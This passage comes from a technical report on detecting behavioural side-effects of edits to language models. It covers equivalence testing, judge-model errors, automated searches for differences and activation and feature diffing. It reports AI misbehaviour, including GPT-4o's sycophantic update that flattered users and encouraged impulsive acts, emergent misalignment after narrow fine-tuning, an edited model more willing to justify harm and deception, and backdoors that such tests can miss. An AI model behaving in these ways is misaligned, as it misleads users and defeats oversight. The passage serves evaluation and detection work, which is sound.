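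For translation, they set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3's scores with and without examples in the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, using BLEU. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference translation. Llama 3 averaged 0.168 and Aya averaged 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 samples.

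With larger models, the same way of setting the tolerance allowed a large change. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, which led to a tolerance of 0.0604. The larger Aya model scored 0.123 on the same task, over 50 percent more than Llama 3 without examples, but ten runs of the test with up to 600 samples found no change beyond the tolerance. That result was consistent with the chosen tolerance, but a developer might well consider the difference important.

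A tolerance of 0.0038 or 0.0604 is also hard to interpret, because it reflects how well the network can tell the scores apart and has no fixed relation to average toxicity or translation quality. In one of the toxicity experiments, the estimated distances for the more altered models kept growing as the network trained on more samples, so the tolerance depends partly on how many samples are used to estimate it. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, a tolerance in percentage points is easier to justify.

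### Testing many behaviours

If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, one for each behaviour, and no behaviour has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.25 percent. In the earlier example with flips on 5 percent of questions, this raises the number of questions needed per behaviour from about 770 to about 1,660.

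Equivalence tests need no such correction if the edit has to pass all of them. If one behaviour has changed too much, the edit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that behaviour's test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. However, a harmless edit will often fail. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1 percent chance of passing all 20. Raising that overall chance to 80 percent takes about 1,930 questions per behaviour in the same example.

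Combining results into one test requires less data but can hide a change in a single behaviour. Kübler and colleagues compared a test that pools all flips with one based on the task that got worse most clearly. The pooled test was better at detecting losses spread over many tasks, and the single-task test was better at detecting a loss in only one. For one 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the single-task test gave 0.014. In Li's experiments, a test that combined all topics never detected a mild decline in quality confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did.

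### Errors in the scores

Evaluators usually use another language model to judge the replies. As in the TruthfulQA experiment, mistakes that the judge makes equally often on both models' answers shrink the measured change, so an equivalence test may pass an edit that it should fail. If the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of truthful answers and misses 20 percent of false ones, a true rise of 2.5 percentage points in false answers will be measured as 1.75, within a tolerance of 2.

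The evaluator can correct for this by lowering the tolerance in the same proportion, from 2 points to 1.4. That roughly doubles the number of questions needed, before counting the extra flips that the judge's mistakes create. The judge's error rates may differ between the two models, so people need to label a sample of replies from each model to estimate them.

Richter and colleagues added random noise to their toxicity scores and found that the test needed more samples but eventually detected as many changes as before. That result doesn't cover a judge that is biased against one model's style. A fixed scoring rule can also greatly affect measured accuracy. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting final answers from a model's text raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. If an edit changes how a model formats its answers, a test using such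 a rule could show a large change in ability where there was none.

If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it. To detect such changes, Li has the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled replies at regular intervals. The model under test can't affect these replies, so a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. This method detected a switch from one Gemini judge to another in all 60 runs. For a single weight edit, it is simpler to have the same version of the judge score the original and edited models' replies at the same time.

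### Choosing the prompts

As with KL, an average can hide a large change on a few prompts, so evaluators may need a separate tolerance for the most sensitive topics.

An evaluator can save effort by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues recommend. They identified these questions by running the original model ten times with some randomness and picking out those it always got right or always got wrong. If half the questions are dropped and none of those would have flipped, a 2-point change becomes a 4-point change, so the evaluator has to adjust the tolerance. The method may suit compression better than deliberate edits, because an edit that removes refusal changes the model's response even to requests that the original would always refuse, and the method would drop those requests.

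### The behaviour has to be named first

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update whose sycophancy nobody had measured before release. The update, released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

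OpenAI's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. User approval was a poor substitute, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy.

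A direct test for sycophancy might have needed little data. OpenAI does not report how often the model gave sycophantic replies, but detecting a rise from, say, 20 to 40 percent takes only about 60 answers from each model. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they could have named the behaviour in advance. The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process.

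Other changes are much harder to anticipate. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find isolated behaviours such as backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Even a broad shift can go unnoticed if it has little to do with the purpose of the edit. For example, few people checking an edit that removes refusal would think to test whether it also makes the model more optimistic about Polish share prices.

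## Searching for behavioural changes that nobody named

An evaluator who can't predict how an edit will change a model can search for differences first and test them afterwards. Some search methods compare what the original and edited models write, and others compare their internal activations.

### Describing differences in plain words

Most searches of model outputs follow a method from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). A language model, the proposer, reads five texts from each of two groups and describes how the second group differs, for example "is more positive". It makes 60 proposals from different samples. Another model, the verifier, then reads 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and judges which text fits each proposal better. The method ranks the proposals by how often the verifier picks the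 text from the second group.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 pairs of text groups that people had already described. A small proposer without a verifier came close to the human description in 7 percent of cases. Adding the verifier raised this to 31 percent, and fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61 percent. A larger proposer reached 76 percent.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to compare two language models. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to the same prompts and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. On other prompts, two judge models compare the answers on each scale, giving +1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference. VibeCheck drops scales on which the judges rarely agree or the average score is close to zero. It then looks for new scales in the answers that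 the remaining scales fail to tell apart. In a comparison of Llama-3-70B with other chat models, the scales identified with 80 percent accuracy which model wrote an answer.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with human annotators' list of differences between ChatGPT's answers and people's. VibeCheck found most of these differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, which was itself a GPT model. A search for lost truthfulness could fail in the same way if the proposer treats the false claims it reads as true.

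### Why discovery and confirmation need separate data

A proposer picks the most striking patterns in the texts it reads, and some of them arise by chance. Suppose an edit changed nothing, and answers vary in 1,000 independent traits, such as length and caution. In 20 pairs of answers, each trait has a 0.6 percent chance of being stronger in the edited model's answer at least 16 times. About six traits will therefore look like clear effects of the edit, and testing them on the same 20 pairs would confirm all six. In 100 fresh pairs, each of the six would be stronger in the edited model's answer only about 50 times.

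Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often such searches report false patterns. Their agents looked for patterns in a single model, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. Madras and colleagues then rechecked every reported pattern with 100 new queries. The table gives averages per run for the text tasks.

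| Method | Patterns reported | Confirmed on recheck | Estimated share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Agent that keeps a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| The same agent, followed by a test on new queries | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | under 1% |

Some real effects are too small to confirm with 100 queries. The estimated false share accounts for this, so it can be lower than the first two columns suggest.

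To test the agents' proposals, Madras and colleagues reserve half of the queries. Each pattern gets an e-value, which works like the wealth in the betting test described earlier, with an average of at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. If there are $K$ candidate patterns and the acceptable false share is $\alpha$, the procedure accepts the $k$ patterns with the highest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of them are at least

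$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

With 15 candidate patterns and an acceptable share of false findings of 10 percent, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 150 to be reported, but five patterns reported together need only 30 each.

Testing reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36 percent across the text and image tasks. On the image tasks, the estimated share of false discoveries sometimes stayed above the 10 percent target, possibly because some proposals were hard to test. The evaluator must also fix $K$ beforehand. An evaluator who sets $K$ to 30 but tests only 15 patterns needs e-values twice as high as with $K = 15$.

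Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns actually tested. To keep its guarantee, the standard version hides the model's replies and the exact e-values from the component that chooses what to test next. On the text tasks, it found 7.1 confirmed patterns per run, compared with 4.4 for a similar method with a fixed $K$.

### Searching edited models

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues apply this kind of search to weight edits in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They group prompts by subject, and for each group GPT-5 reads 20 replies from the original model and 20 from the edited one, then describes a difference. A judge model then reads replies to other prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. Pope and colleagues accept descriptions whose scores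 separate the two models, using a correction that limits the expected share of false descriptions among those accepted to 5 percent. Each description costs about nine cents to produce and test.

They first checked the search on known differences by telling a copy of Gemini to play each of 36 personas. The search identified the right persona in every run. On average, it did so from 65 percent of the prompt groups about other subjects. The rate was only 10 percent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a view the model rarely expressed even when told to.

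Pope and colleagues then made ten ROME fact edits to Llama 3 8B. The edited model's probability of answering "yes" to statements about personality and values hardly changed, but its longer replies did. The search found differences in 41 of 135 groups of such statements, and in 37 of 50 groups of unfinished sentences from BOLD, a test of social bias. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One edit had changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits probably affected replies on unrelated subjects. A test for the word "Tirana" alone would have missed the mentions of Belarus.

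According to the search, the edited model was also more willing to justify harm and deception. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a language model's summary of the accepted descriptions, and Pope and colleagues did not test the summary's themes separately. A description often combines several differences, and passing the test shows only that the description as a whole helps to identify the model. The ethical shift would need its own test, with a stated tolerance, before anyone relied on it.

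For a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, the search accepted none of the 135 descriptions from the personality statements but about ten of the 50 from BOLD, where the edited model gave vaguer and less accurate completions. The lack of accepted descriptions from the personality statements suggests that the search doesn't report false differences when there is little to find. The number accepted also depends on the judge. After the fact edits, the search accepted an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts with the original judge, but 14 and 17 with two others.

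Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, searched for differences in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They used 1,000 prompts from real users and tested the proposed differences on 500 others. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4 percent of the test prompts, but each time it matched the fine-tuned model's reply. The description that its replies were shorter applied to 83 percent.

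Kempf and colleagues report how often a difference appears (frequency) separately from how often it points to the right model (accuracy), because a combined score can hide a rare but serious change:

$$\text{net difference}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for changed benchmark answers. The harmful advice has a net difference of 3.4 percent, the same score a trait would get if it appeared on every prompt but identified the right model only 51.7 percent of the time.

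### Average differences in activations

The methods above can find only differences that appear in the replies. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, instead compared activations on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens and computed the average difference at each position $j$:

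$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Averaging the differences over many texts tends to cancel those that depend on the particular text, leaving whatever the fine-tuning added to every text. Minder and colleagues looked at which tokens this average difference makes more likely. For one model, which had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

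They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models by asking a language-model agent to work out what each had learned. With the activation results and up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91 percent of them. Without those results, it managed 39 percent even with 50 questions. Even with the results, it found most of the specific details for only 30 percent of the models, so the method is better at identifying the general subject of a change than at describing the change in detail.

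Minder and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the difference affects what the models write. In the first, they added it to a fine-tuned model's activations, and replies to unrelated prompts came to resemble the training data. In the second, they replaced the part of the activations along the direction of the difference with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training data less well. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, while the result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear.

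These traces are probably much stronger than those an evaluator would usually face. Minder and colleagues call them "artificially strong" because every training example was about the same subject. When they mixed in one ordinary text for each training example, the agent could, on average, name no more than the general subject. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

### Learned features that change

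An average difference combines everything that changed. A sparse autoencoder can separate it into parts. This is a network trained to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $f_i$ is a feature and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. OpenAI researchers used a dictionary of two million features to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. They measured each feature's strength on open-ended prompts before and after training and ranked the features by how much their strength changed.

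OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a feature whose activation rose much more after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "misaligned persona" feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the features whose activation fell, including the one that fell most, which is normally active at the start of every assistant reply.

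With two million features, a large change in one may be a coincidence or a side effect, so the researchers altered the features directly. Strengthening the misaligned persona feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Weakening it almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but only partly reduced it in one trained on bad legal information. Restoring the assistant feature brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. Restoring many of the other features that had become less active could also reduce misalignment, but weakening them in the original model had a limited effect, so their loss alone doesn't explain the misbehaviour.

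These experiments are good evidence that the features influence the behaviour, but they don't show that feature comparison can find an unknown problem. The researchers already knew that the models were misaligned and ranked the features on prompts that revealed the misalignment. Someone without that knowledge would have a long list of changed features and no easy way to tell which ones mattered.

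### Why a search can find what an average divergence misses

These searches average changes with their signs, while a divergence score averages something closer to their squares. Suppose an edit shifts the log-odds of a cautious reply by $d_i$ on prompt $i$. If $\bar d$ is the average shift and $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2=\bar d^{\,2}+s^2$$

When the shifts are small and starting probabilities are similar across prompts, the average KL is roughly proportional to the mean squared shift. If the average shift is a tenth of the shifts' standard deviation $s$, it contributes only about 1 percent of the KL. But over 10,000 prompts, the average has a standard error of $s/100$, so the shift is ten standard errors from zero and easy to detect.

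Kempf and colleagues also tried using KL to guide a search. They found the tokens where the predictions of two versions of Gemini differed most, relative to their uncertainty, and had a language model compare the two versions' continuations. The differences were mainly in formatting, such as whether an equation had one dollar sign or two around it, so the largest divergences can occur at tokens that hardly matter to users.

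### What a search can miss

A search can miss a behavioural change if few of its prompts are likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues also examined a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, and neither of the two methods they compared detected this change. The model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Even on those 57, the original and fine-tuned models each made the assumption in less than 7 percent of replies, with no significant difference between them.

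A search can also miss a moderate shift even when it uses the right prompts. Pope and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well a description separates two models, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. In the fact-editing experiment, with 200 replies per description, the weakest accepted differences had an AUC of about 0.58 to 0.60. In the earlier TruthfulQA experiment, the edit to Qwen raised the share of answers with a false claim by 12 percentage points. A judge that recognised every false claim but saw one answer at a time would reach an AUC of only 0.56. The search would probably have missed this shift unless other differences in the answers helped, although McNemar's test on that one named error detected it easily.

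Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only the differences a method finds, not those it misses. Planting known changes, as Pope and colleagues did with personas, gives some idea of how many changes a search would miss. But researchers can plant only changes they have thought of, and a search that finds an obvious persona may still miss a small increase in false claims.
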